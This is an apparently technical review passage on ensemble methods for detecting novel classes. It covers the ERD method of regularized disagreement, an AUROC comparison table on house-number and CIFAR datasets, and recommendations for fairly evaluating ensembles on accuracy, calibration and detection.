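*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, first posted in 2020, describes ERD, a method meant to make ensemble members disagree only on unfamiliar inputs. ERD needs unlabelled data that contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper's motivating example is a hospital's X-rays from the past week, which may include cases of a new disease.

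ERD starts every member from the same trained classifier and assigns each one a different arbitrary label for all the unlabelled images. For example, one member learns to call them all "ship" and another "cat", while both continue to train on the correctly labelled data.

A network takes longer to learn the wrong label "ship" for a familiar image of a cow than for an image from a new class, because many images similar to the cow have the correct label. ERD therefore stops training when accuracy on held-out familiar data is highest, before the ensemble members have learned the wrong labels for familiar images. A suitable stopping point has been proved to exist for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters, and larger networks showed the same order of learning in experiments.

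ERD detects new classes by averaging the distance between the predictions of each pair of ensemble members. The next table gives the AUROC for five-member ensembles with either this disagreement score or the entropy of the averaged prediction. In the last three rows, half of a dataset's classes are familiar and the other half are new.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Deep ensemble, entropy | Deep ensemble, disagreement | ERD, entropy | ERD, disagreement |
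|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| House numbers, half | Other half | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, half | Other half | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, half | Other half | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The disagreement score never beat entropy for the ordinary ensemble, but it always matched or beat entropy for ERD. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, switching from entropy to disagreement took the same ERD ensemble from worse than guessing to perfect. This is probably because five members confident in five different labels have a total entropy of only ln 5, or 1.61, and uncertain predictions spread over 100 classes can exceed that. Xia and Bouganis's results are therefore evidence against using disagreement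 scores with ordinary ensembles, but not against using them with ensembles trained to disagree on the right inputs. PDS, the score Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, also became useful only after training for disagreement.

ERD's advantage comes partly from its data. Half of the unlabelled images in the main experiments were unfamiliar, and the test images came from the same sources, so ERD is not a method without OOD data. But those images do not fully explain the advantage, because a single classifier trained to tell the labelled set from the unlabelled one had a lower AUROC than ERD with three members. The classifier had 0.85 against ERD's 0.89 on the split of CIFAR-10, and 0.66 against 0.81 on the split of CIFAR-100.

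Even with this help, new classes that resemble the familiar ones remained harder to detect. The members learn arbitrary labels for such images more slowly, so training stops before they disagree on all of them. The problem is harder for methods without OOD data, because they have no information about where outside the training set they should avoid creating disagreement.

### What a fair test must report

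A fair test would report accuracy, calibration and detection for the same trained ensemble. Choosing a different ensemble for each measure can hide a trade-off, as it did for SED, where the ensemble that best detected corrupted images had an accuracy of 1.0%. A fair test would also report calibration separately for familiar and shifted data, because an improvement on one may not extend to the other. For example, Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles improved likelihood on new traffic cameras but not on familiar ones.

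The comparison should also include a single network that uses as much compute as the whole ensemble, and is therefore larger than any one member. This network should use methods that add little compute, such as temperature scaling for calibration and an energy score for out-of-distribution detection. The comparison should also include an ordinary deep ensemble of the same size, to separate the effect of the added diversity from that of averaging several networks.

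Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several measures and matching computation, and Zamyatin and colleagues recommend reporting entropy and disagreement alongside these measures. Listing average member entropy and mutual information separately for each test set would show whether an ensemble's uncertainty comes from disagreement between members or from the uncertainty of each member.

Each of the studies above provides only part of this. Abe and colleagues compare ensembles with larger networks, but match them by performance instead of compute and do not test how well they detect new classes. Xia and Bouganis test detection thoroughly but do not report calibration or include a larger network. Zamyatin and colleagues report all three measures, but their single network has the same design as one member of the deep ensemble, so it uses only a fraction of the ensemble's compute.
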